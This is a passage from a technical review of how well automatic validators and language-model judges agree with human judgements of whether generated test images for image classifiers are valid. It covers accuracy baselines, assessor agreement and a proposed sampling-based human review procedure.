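On MNIST, neither DAIV nor SelfOracle rejected any of the 19 invalid images, so every rejection was a mistake. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image. Across the three datasets, people considered 819 of the 914 images valid, so accepting every image would have matched their judgement 90% of the time. DAIV matched it 70% of the time and SelfOracle 81%.

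Accuracy is misleading here because so few of the images are invalid. With v again as the share of valid images, and t and f as the shares of valid and invalid images that pass,

accuracy = vt + (1 − v)(1 − f)

On MNIST, the share of valid images, v, is 0.96. If two validators treat valid images alike, one that catches every invalid image is therefore only 4 percentage points more accurate than one that catches none, even though a validator's whole purpose is to catch invalid images.

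Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging t and 1 − f, which gives valid and invalid images equal weight. A validator that accepts every image always scores 50%. On MNIST, DAIV scores 35% and SelfOracle 43%, both below that baseline. On SVHN, DAIV scores 65% and SelfOracle 63%, which reverses their order.

Even the SVHN scores overstate how well the validators match human judgement. All 29 invalid images that SelfOracle caught came from DeepJanus. SelfOracle rejected all but one of that generator's colourless drawings, and the one it accepted was invalid, so it had effectively learned to recognise the generator's style. Among DeepXplore's house numbers, DAIV rejected 31 of the 52 valid images and 10 of the 16 invalid ones, or about 60% of each, so its verdict was almost unrelated to validity.

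The DeepXplore digits gave the worst results. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 valid digits and SelfOracle rejected 60, but both accepted all 18 invalid ones. Background noise accounts for many of the false rejections. Some of the invalid digits they accepted were almost uniform, and an autoencoder can probably rebuild such images easily.

Other studies also suggest that similarity to the training data is a weak guide to validity. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, the correlation between an autoencoder's reconstruction error and human validity labels was close to zero, at 0.02 on the power-grid photographs and −0.09 on CIFAR-10. *TestifAI* (2026) compares the features of altered and unaltered images using Kernel Inception Distance, and finds that images with the same score can be identifiable or unidentifiable.

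The accuracy figures also leave out the hardest cases, the images on which the assessors disagreed. A tester who uses a validator on a new batch has to deal with such images too.

### Comparing distances, densities and reconstruction

Zhang, Keung and colleagues, in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), compared DAIV and DeepSVDD with two other validators. DeepKNN measures the distance between an image's features and those of its k-th nearest training image, with k set to 50 for MNIST. PixelCNN++ estimates the probability of each pixel from the pixels before it and combines these into a probability for the whole image. For both, they chose the threshold at which 95% of real test images pass.

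They used MNIST and Udacity, a set of road pictures taken from inside a car, for which the model under test predicts a steering angle. DLFuzz, Sinvad and three versions of DeepXplore each produced 100 images per dataset. People judged 419 of the 500 MNIST images and 375 of the 500 Udacity images valid. Adding up the published counts gives these totals:

| Validator | MNIST accuracy | Invalid rejected, of 81 | Valid rejected, of 419 | Udacity accuracy | Invalid rejected, of 125 | Valid rejected, of 375 |
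|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 51% | 10 | 176 | 60% | 0 | 74 |
| DeepSVDD | 69% | 9 | 85 | 77% | 14 | 6 |
| DeepKNN | 72% | 38 | 95 | 72% | 17 | 30 |
| PixelCNN++ | 49% | 51 | 225 | 62% | 75 | 141 |
| Accepting everything | 84% | 0 | 0 | 75% | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that average accuracy ranged from 49% to 77%, and for complex datasets they recommend the validators that compare features. Of the eight results, only DeepSVDD's on Udacity is more accurate than accepting every image, by 8 images out of 500. DeepKNN is more useful on MNIST than its accuracy suggests, since it rejected 47% of the invalid digits and 23% of the valid ones. A tester with far more images than reviewers can check might accept losing those valid images.

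PixelCNN++ caught the most invalid images on both datasets, but its Udacity result again depends on the generator. All 75 invalid road pictures it caught came from Sinvad, whose pictures were so blurred that people rejected all 100. The other three validators accepted at least 99 of them. PixelCNN++ also rejected all 100 of DLFuzz's road pictures, though people considered them all valid.

The human labels for the same generator also differ between studies. People accepted 52% of Sinvad's MNIST images in this study, whereas in Riccio and Tonella's study they accepted all the images on which assessors agreed. Differences in the seeds, generator settings and answer options may have contributed. A validator's accuracy in one study therefore cannot be assumed to hold in another, even when the generator and dataset have the same names.

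Zhang and colleagues then used the validators to steer the generators. They added the validator's score, with a weight of 0.01, to the quantity each generator maximises, and kept only images that passed the validator. Dola and colleagues had done something similar with their autoencoder, but Zhang and colleagues had people judge the resulting images. The number of valid images per 100 rose in four of the eight combinations, by 2, 3, 3 and 10. Three others were already at 100, and one stayed at 99. The three smallest gains could easily be due to chance.

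### Learning from human labels

Riccio and Tonella had suggested giving validators information about meaning, possibly collected from people, and DeepNaqqal does this. Maryam and colleagues reused the 500 MNIST and 500 SVHN images from the earlier study. The earlier ImageNet set had only 80 images, so they generated a set of 480 and had crowdworkers label it. As before, they discarded images on which two people disagreed. They also tested DeepNaqqal with smaller networks on MNIST and SVHN and repeated every experiment seven times.

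The table gives the accuracy of each validator. The last row uses the share of valid images in Riccio and Tonella's data, which should be close to the share in the test sets.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal with VGG16 | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DeepNaqqal with a smaller network | 97.2% | 76.9% | Not tested |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
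| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepting everything | 96.0% | 80.9% | Not reported |

DeepNaqqal with VGG16 agrees best with human judgement on all three datasets. The paper's text gives DeepNaqqal's lead over DeepSVDD on SVHN as up to 0.8%, but the paper's table gives 6.7 points. On MNIST and SVHN, DeepNaqqal is also the only validator that does better than accepting every image, although with the smaller network it does so only on MNIST.

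DeepNaqqal's lead over accepting every image is much smaller than its lead over other validators. On MNIST, it beats accepting everything by 2 points, or about three of the roughly 143 test digits, and SelfOracle by almost 15 points. On ImageNet, it beats DAIV by 1.4 points, or about two of at most 144 images. DAIV accepted every ImageNet image in the earlier study. If it still accepted nearly all of them, then around 95% of the images were valid and DeepNaqqal gained only about one point over accepting everything.

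Maryam and colleagues report accuracy without separate counts of false acceptances and false rejections, but we can still calculate the minimum share of invalid images that DeepNaqqal catches. On MNIST, 4% of the images are invalid and DeepNaqqal is wrong on 2% of all images, so it catches at least half of the invalid ones even if every error is a false acceptance. DAIV and SelfOracle caught none of the invalid images on MNIST. By the same reasoning, DeepNaqqal catches at least a quarter of the invalid images on SVHN.

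DeepNaqqal also seems to need few labels. When it was trained on a tenth of the training set, its accuracy fell by 1.4 points on MNIST, 3.3 on SVHN and 2.8 on ImageNet. The MNIST result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the remaining accuracy of 96.7% is barely above the 96.0% for accepting everything. A random tenth of the labelled training digits is about 33 images, of which only one or two would be invalid, and a validator needs more than that to learn what invalid digits look like.

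The choice of seeds also limits the results. Every digit in the data was generated as a "5" and every photograph as a pizza, so the study does not show how well the validator would judge a malformed "8" or dog. DeepNaqqal also does not check label preservation, since a validator trained on these human labels should accept a clear digit of any class.

### Images from an unfamiliar generator

To see how DeepNaqqal copes with a new generator, Maryam and colleagues trained it on all the generators except one and then tested it on the one they had left out. The published figures for DAIV and SelfOracle match Riccio and Tonella's counts, so those counts also show how well accepting everything would have done on the same images:

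| Dataset and generator left out | DeepNaqqal | SelfOracle | DeepSVDD | GPT-5.1 | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 84.3% | 16.1% | 55.9% | 84.9% | 80.6% |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 75.8% | 26.3% | 100% |
| MNIST, Sinvad | 97.9% | 100% | 95.8% | 92.7% | 100% |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 98.9% | 98.9% | 94.7% | 93.6% | 98.9% |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 98.8% | 100% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 100% |
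| MNIST, average | 96.0% | 83.0% | 82.6% | 78.3% | 95.9% |
| SVHN, DeepXplore | 86.8% | 75.0% | 69.1% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 84.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 82.2% | 95.9% |
| SVHN, Sinvad | 82.6% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 82.4% | 90.5% |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 81.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 73.7% | 38.2% | 60.5% | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| SVHN, average | 81.9% | 76.2% | 79.5% | 76.6% | 80.9% |

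DeepNaqqal's accuracy is steadier than that of the other validators, and Maryam and colleagues conclude that it generalises well to unseen generators. But on average it is no more accurate than accepting every image on MNIST, and only one point more accurate on SVHN. It does better than accepting every image on DeepXplore's images and DeepJanus's house numbers, which both include many invalid images, but it loses most of those gains by rejecting valid images from other generators. Its error rate on DLFuzz's house numbers implies that it rejected at least 8 of the 70 valid ones.

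On ImageNet, it averaged 92.9% on unseen generators, slightly below DAIV's 93.9%. Sinvad's images were the hardest to judge. DeepNaqqal, DAIV and LLaVA all scored 77.3% on them, the same score they would get by accepting every image if 77.3% were valid.

Validators are considerably more accurate when trained on labelled images from the generator they will check. When Maryam and colleagues trained and tested DeepNaqqal on one generator at a time, its average accuracy on SVHN was 90.0%, compared with 81.9% for unseen generators. On Sinvad's photographs, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 86.3%. These tests used only around 20 to 35 images per generator, so the individual figures are imprecise, but they agree with Lee and Kang's results for detectors tested on a new dataset.

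This kind of training was impossible on MNIST for three of the generators. People had rejected none of the digits these generators produced, so there were no invalid examples to learn from.

### Language models with a written definition

Maryam and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 and the open model LLaVA. Each prompt contained a definition of validity for the dataset and one image. They set the temperature to 0 to make the answers as repeatable as possible. When they added examples of valid and invalid images to the prompt, the models repeated the examples' labels regardless of what the new image showed.

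GPT-5.1 was the best of the three models on every dataset, but on MNIST and SVHN it did worse than accepting every image. Most of its MNIST errors were on digits from one generator, DLFuzz. People accepted all 99 of these digits, but GPT-5.1 accepted only 26 and GPT-4o 46. On digits from the other four generators, GPT-5.1's average accuracy was 91%. LLaVA, by contrast, accepted 95 of DLFuzz's digits but agreed with people on only 32% of those from Feature Perturbations.

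Maryam and colleagues suspect that the models saw few images like these in training. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked whether the image was a plausible example of the domain. DLFuzz adds noise, and a noisy digit can be easy to read without being a plausible scan of handwriting. The models may therefore have been judging realism, while the people only had to name the digit. A tester could check this by changing the prompt's definition of a valid image and rerunning the same images.

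GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. No trial of 2026 models on the validity of test inputs seems to have been published, but some studies of related tasks give an indication:

- *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) asked models and people to find flaws in AI-generated images. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview both scored above 80% overall, while the best human score was about three-quarters.
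- *ImagenWorld* (2026) compared a model's ratings of generated images with people's. The rank correlation was 0.70 for relevance to the prompt and 0.57 for coherence. For visual defects, the model agreed with people less well than people agreed with one another, and it was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text.
- *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini judge the realism of synthetic changes to photographs. Agreement between models, measured by a kappa that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.37 to 0.69. There was no comparison with human judges.

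A model that is good at finding flaws could reject many valid test images, because a flawed image can still be recognisable. The leniency in *ImagenWorld* would instead let malformed images through. Maryam and colleagues have published their labelled images, so a tester could run a current model on them and count both kinds of error before using that model as a validator.

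## What people find in images that passed

Automatic validators often disagree with people, so Merabishvili and colleagues had people judge the boundary images that remained after the search and the screen. The reviewers rejected 40% of the style-mixed images on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, but only 4% on Fashion MNIST, although the SSIM and L2 limits were the same for all three datasets.

Two assessors reviewed the test images, which were sorted into one folder for each dataset and class. They had no information about the truncation level, the search method or the classifier's output. They marked each image as a valid or invalid example of its source class and discussed any differences until they agreed.

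The table shows how many of the 25 images in each setting they accepted:

| Setting | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style mixing, no truncation | 11 | 23 | 13 |
| Style mixing, ψ = 0.9 | 12 | 24 | 13 |
| Style mixing, ψ = 0.8 | 16 | 25 | 16 |
| Style mixing, ψ = 0.7 | 14 | 25 | 15 |
| Style mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 24 | 17 |
| Style mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 17 | 25 | 16 |
| Style mixing, adaptive | 15 | 22 | 13 |
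| All style mixing, of 175 | 105 (60%) | 168 (96%) | 103 (59%) |
| First-flip | 19 | 25 | 16 |

Some of the rejected digits may have been readable, because a clear "6" in the folder for "5" should also get a "no". In the earlier Mimicry study by Weißl and colleagues, which set no similarity limits, people recognised some digit about twice as often as they recognised the source digit. So 40% of the MNIST images failed as tests of their source class, but probably fewer showed no digit at all.

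### How much 25 images can show

On MNIST, acceptance rose from 44% (11 of 25 images) without truncation to 80% (20 of 25) at ψ = 0.6. With so few images, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 27% to 63% and 61% to 91% respectively. If truncation made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 2% of such comparisons. The evidence is weaker than the 2% figure suggests, because 0.6 is the best of several settings and nobody had chosen it in advance.

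Combining settings gives steadier estimates. On MNIST, people accepted 52% of the images from the three weakest fixed settings (1.0, 0.9 and 0.8) and 68% of those from the three strongest. This 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points. On CIFAR-10 the shares were 56% and 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results support a modest benefit from truncation on MNIST but do not establish 0.6 as the best value. A study needs about 80 images per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true acceptance rates of 60% and 80%.

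Merabishvili and colleagues used the same list of seeds at every truncation level. This makes the levels easier to compare, since an unusually easy seed can improve the results at all of them. But one seed can supply images to several settings, so the 175 style-mixing images for a dataset are not 175 independent cases, and an interval calculated from the combined total will be too narrow. A better analysis would compare people's judgments of the same seed at two truncation levels, which requires results for individual seeds.

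### Mismatches in the published figures

The paper defines its fault rate as the share of accepted images that the classifier gets wrong. By that definition the rate should be 100% everywhere, because the search records an image only if the classifier no longer predicts the source class. The published figures instead divide the number of accepted images by the number of seeds, so they depend largely on how many seeds the search needed to find its 25 images. On Fashion MNIST, the published rate was 13.0% for the adaptive setting and 5.3% without truncation, although people accepted one image fewer in the adaptive setting.

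The paper also describes seeds per accepted image as a measure of human effort, but people did not review the seeds. On MNIST, the adaptive setting saved computation, needing 10.7 seeds per accepted image compared with 22.8 at ψ = 0.6. But the assessors had to review more images for each one they accepted, 1.7 compared with 1.3.

Several other statements conflict with the table:

- The text gives 42.00 seeds per accepted image on MNIST without truncation. The table's 504 seeds and 11 accepted images give 45.8. The lower figure would fit 12 accepted images.
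- The text says that seed use on Fashion MNIST fell from 526 at ψ = 0.6 to 161 with the adaptive setting. In the table, 526 belongs to ψ = 0.5 and the adaptive setting used 169. The 161 seeds belong to MNIST.
- The caption promises a column on efficiency that the table does not contain.
- The abstract credits style mixing with a higher fault rate and better validity than truncation alone. In the table, people accepted a larger share of first-flip images than of style-mixing images overall on all three datasets. First-flip also had the highest fault rate on Fashion MNIST, at 26.8%.

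The last mismatch matters most because a tester who read only the abstract would choose the wrong search method for Fashion MNIST. The counts of accepted images are the safest figures to use, since they at least agree with the percentages beside them.

### How other studies question their reviewers

Riccio and Tonella recruited their 220 assessors through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. Each of the 110 surveys contained about ten images, mixed from all the generators, and went to two people. The digit surveys did not reveal which label the generator intended. For photographs, listing a thousand classes would have been impractical, so the assessors chose between the expected class, the class the classifier had predicted, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects".

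*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* used the same procedure with 364 assessors and 182 surveys. For photographs, it added the eight classes that the classifier predicted most often to the expected class and the two general answers, so assessors could name more of the classes that an image might have turned into.

Both studies relied on a single attention question per survey. Someone clicking at random has a 1 in 11 chance of passing it with eleven options and a 1 in 4 chance with four. Inattention is common enough for this to matter. Weißl and colleagues recruited 30 people per dataset on the same marketplace and discarded about a third of them for failing the attention question.

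Their study had far fewer images but about 20 valid answers for each one. Participants first saw examples from the real dataset, then were asked to select every class they could recognise in the generated image. This suits boundary testing, because a person who sees both a "5" and a "6" can report both. However, the published table gives only the average share for the source class and for the rival class, so it does not show how often people selected both.

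Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, used a yes-or-no question like the one in the 2026 study. Their generator produces an image with a label, and a person decides whether the pair is valid. They argue that this is much simpler than labelling an image from scratch, especially when there are many classes. Each check took 1.7 seconds for a digit and 2.0 seconds for a garment, so one person could check 1,000 images in about half an hour. At that speed, each assessor in the 2026 study would have needed 20 minutes for all 600 images, not counting the discussions.

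The drawback is that a tester cannot tell from a "no" whether the generator produced an unreadable image or a readable image of another class. The first problem calls for a better generator or a stricter validity check, and the second calls for a check on the label.

Byun and colleagues also provide a useful comparison between two ways of finding errors. One drew random latent vectors, and the other searched for images about which the classifier was uncertain. Each produced 1,000 apparent errors per dataset:

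| Method | Valid, MNIST | Valid, Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 663 | 687 |
| Search for uncertainty | 310 | 542 |

Searching for uncertainty halved the number of valid digits, even though the search also rewarded latent vectors near the centre of the distribution, which should give more typical images. Boundary testing looks for similar images, so its output may need more human checking than randomly sampled errors do. FID, which measures how closely a generated set resembles a real one, would not have revealed the problem on Fashion MNIST, where it was slightly better for the search (66.9 compared with 69.7) even though fewer of the images were valid.

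### Valid images that show a different class

Riccio and Tonella asked for a label, so they could measure validity and label preservation separately. In the table, the percentage of valid images covers only images on which the two assessors agreed, and the percentage that kept their label is out of the valid images.

| Generator | MNIST, valid | MNIST, label kept | SVHN, valid | SVHN, label kept | ImageNet, valid | ImageNet, label kept |
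|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | Not tested | Not tested |

Sinvad's house-number images are the most extreme case. People considered 90% of them valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a "5". Of the 100 errors that Sinvad reported, at most about six were confirmed classifier mistakes.

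On MNIST, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, the two generators that change latent vectors, had almost perfect validity but preserved less than 60% of labels, compared with at least 92% for the pixel-changing generators and DeepJanus. A generative model can turn one clean digit into another, while a clean digit with added noise is usually still readable as the same digit. Mimicry also works with latent vectors, so checking its images' labels is at least as important as checking their validity.

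*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* compares three kinds of generative model under the same search. They are variational autoencoders, GANs and Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that the researchers adapted to each dataset. The search worked as follows:

1. Generate 100 seeds for each model and task, and drop those that the classifier mislabels.
2. Make 25 slightly different versions of each remaining latent vector.
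3. Score each image by the probability of its expected class minus the highest probability of any other class. This equals the output margin until the prediction changes, and then becomes negative.
4. Combine and alter the ten latent vectors with the lowest scores, keeping their values within the range that the model normally uses.
5. Stop when the classifier mislabels an image, or after 250 rounds.

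The researchers ran the search with a small and a large initial change to the latent vector. The results below are for the large one, as a share of all the misclassified images:

| Task | Valid, autoencoder | Valid, GAN | Valid, diffusion | Valid and label kept, autoencoder | Valid and label kept, GAN | Valid and label kept, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74% | 70% | 40% | 36% | 44% | 14% |
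| SVHN | 39% | 36% | 23% | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 32% | 62% | 10% | 7% | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 100% | 84% | 94% | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 80% | 87% | 100% | 60% | 44% | 86% |

With the large change, the search produced 1,104 misclassified images across all models and tasks. Both assessors considered 62% of them valid, but only 33% were valid and still showed the expected class. The assessors therefore did not confirm about two-thirds of the apparent errors.

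No model was best on every dataset. Diffusion did well on photographs and badly on digits, possibly because Stable Diffusion was trained on colour pictures before the researchers adapted it to digits. According to the paper's text, diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as GANs on CIFAR-10, but the counts in the table are 37 and 5, which differ by 32 and have a ratio of about 7.

The autoencoder's perfect validity for teddy bears comes from 14 images, because the classifier had recognised only that many of its 100 seeds, compared with 85 of the GAN's and 87 of the diffusion model's. Checking seeds with a classifier can thus leave a small set of good images from a weak generator, and a high acceptance rate does not show how many seeds the check discarded.

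The researchers found no clear evidence that the larger change harmed validity or label preservation, but their house-number results are a reason for some caution. On those images, the larger change raised the number of apparent errors from 135 to 244, while the number of valid images that kept their label stayed at 27. Reviewers therefore had more errors to check but got no additional usable tests overall.

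### How reliable the human standard is

If two careful people cannot agree about an image, calling either answer correct is somewhat arbitrary. Riccio and Tonella report agreement of 93% to 99% on MNIST, 68% to 76% on SVHN, and 50% on Sinvad's ImageNet images.

Some agreement would happen by chance. If a share q of all answers is "valid", two people who answer at random in that proportion agree with probability

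q² + (1 − q)²

For Sinvad's 20 ImageNet pictures, both assessors answered "valid" for 6, both answered "invalid" for 4, and they disagreed on 10. The share of "valid" answers, q, was 0.55, so random answers would agree 50.5% of the time, about the same as the observed 50%. On house numbers, the assessors agreed on 73% of images, compared with 60% expected by chance. On MNIST, the figures were 96% and 89%. The samples from single generators are small, but the house-number result covers 500 images and suggests that people only partly share a standard of validity for such images.

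Even these figures may be too favourable, because two people count as agreeing that an image is valid if both assign it a class, even if the classes differ. An image that one person reads as a "3" and the other as an "8" counts as valid, although their disagreement suggests that nobody could label it with confidence.

How a study treats images on which the assessors disagree can change its result more than the choice of generator does. Riccio and Tonella discard these images, which gives the percentages in the second column of the next table. The benchmark of generative models keeps them in the total but counts only images that both assessors accept, which gives the third column. The last column uses the most generous rule, counting every image that at least one assessor accepts.

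| Generator and dataset | Valid, disagreements discarded | Valid if both accept | Valid if at least one accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, SVHN | 77% | 52% | 84% |
| DLFuzz, SVHN | 96% | 70% | 97% |
| Sinvad, SVHN | 90% | 67% | 93% |
| Feature Perturbations, SVHN | 81% | 61% | 86% |
| DeepJanus, SVHN | 61% | 46% | 70% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 60% | 30% | 80% |

The same answers about Sinvad's house numbers can thus support a validity rate of 67%, 90% or 93%. Percentages from the two studies are comparable only if they are recalculated with the same rule. Discarding disagreements also removes the most ambiguous images, which are common in boundary testing.

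In the 2026 study, the two assessors reached a final answer for every image through discussion. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let the more confident assessor persuade the other. Merabishvili and colleagues do not report how often the assessors disagreed at first, so initial agreement could have been anywhere from near-perfect to the level seen on house numbers. They acknowledge that a small review with two people is subjective and treat it as a light check of plausibility.

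Showing the class name may also have raised acceptance. A blurred garment can look like a coat, a pullover or a shirt, and someone who knows it is meant to be a pullover may readily accept it. In the earlier Mimicry study, people selected the source class in 42% of cases on Fashion MNIST, while the assessors in the 2026 study accepted 96%. The gaps were much smaller for MNIST (46% and 60%) and CIFAR-10 (47% and 59%), as one would expect if a class name helped most with classes that look alike.

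The comparison is only suggestive, because the 2026 study also limited how far an image could move from its source and tested different classifiers. A tester could measure the effect by showing assessors some images with the right class name, some with a plausible wrong one and some with none. Sorting the images into folders by class, as in the 2026 review, may strengthen the effect, since the assessor sees one supposed "5" after another.

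Low resolution limits how well reviewers can judge an image. Riccio and Tonella suggest it as a reason for the lower validity of house numbers, which are only 32 pixels wide and often include parts of neighbouring digits. In an experiment by Sharif and colleagues, people correctly labelled 93% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, so reviewers might reject some images even from a perfect generator. A tester therefore needs to include real images in the same review to tell how many rejections are due to the generator.

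Higher resolution does not always make the intended classes recognisable. Weißl and colleagues also tested ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, and people selected the source class in only 19% of cases and the rival in 6%. In about 75% of cases, they selected neither of the two classes that the generator had mixed, including 29% in which they selected no class and about 46% in which they selected only other classes. The ten possible classes included three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, so some people may have recognised a shark but chosen the wrong kind. The definition of validity requires someone who knows the domain, and a few example pictures may not teach people enough to make such distinctions.

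### A review that includes rejected images

None of these procedures measures what a screen wrongly rejects. On MNIST without truncation, 479 of the 504 seeds in the 2026 study produced no boundary pair, and the human review covered only the 25 that did. A tester can correct this without reviewing everything:

1. Record where each image leaves the process. It may fail the source check, never change the classifier's prediction, or change the prediction but fail the similarity limits.
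2. Draw random samples from the images that pass and from those that fail the source check or the similarity limits. Include at most one image per seed.
3. Add real test images and some obviously unrecognisable ones. The real images show how well people can do at this resolution, and the unrecognisable ones show whether they are paying attention.
4. Shuffle all the images together, hide their origin and enlarge them all in the same way.
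5. Ask three people, working separately, to choose a label, "more than one label fits" or "nothing recognisable". Do not show the intended class.
6. Save these answers before any discussion. Count an image as valid if at least two people choose the same single label, and as label-preserving if that label is the source class.
7. Report ambiguous images separately, along with the agreement between reviewers and the number of images behind every percentage.

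A small sample of the source images from accepted pairs is also worth reviewing, since the assessors in the 2026 study reviewed only the flipped images. If a bad test image has a good source, the search degraded the image. If the source is also bad, the confidence and margin conditions failed to filter out that source.

If people find that an image rejected by the source check is valid and correctly labelled, either the classifier misclassified it or, if only its confidence or margin was too low, the screen discarded a usable seed. If they find that an image rejected by the similarity limits is valid and label-preserving, the screen discarded a usable test.

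Suppose that 2,000 images change the classifier's prediction, and the similarity limits accept 500 and reject 1,500. The tester has 200 from each group reviewed, and people find that 150 of the accepted images and 60 of the rejected ones are valid and keep their label:

| Group | Images | Usable in the sample | Estimated usable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the limits | 500 | 75% | 375 |
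| Rejected by the limits | 1,500 | 30% | 450 |

The limits greatly increase the share of usable images in the accepted group, but they also discard an estimated 450 of the 825 usable images, more than half. Reviewing only the accepted images would have shown that 75% were usable, but not how many usable images were lost. The estimate of 450 is uncertain by about 95 in either direction, so the loss is large even at the low end.

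The tester must scale each sample up to the size of its group, as the table does. Adding the samples without scaling them would give 210 usable images out of 400, or 53%, while the estimated share among all 2,000 images is 41%.

Three people would spend a total of 40 minutes on the 400 images at 2 seconds per answer, the speed that Byun and colleagues report for garments. Choosing among a dozen answers takes longer than answering yes or no. But even at 10 seconds per answer, the work would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, or a little over an hour per person.
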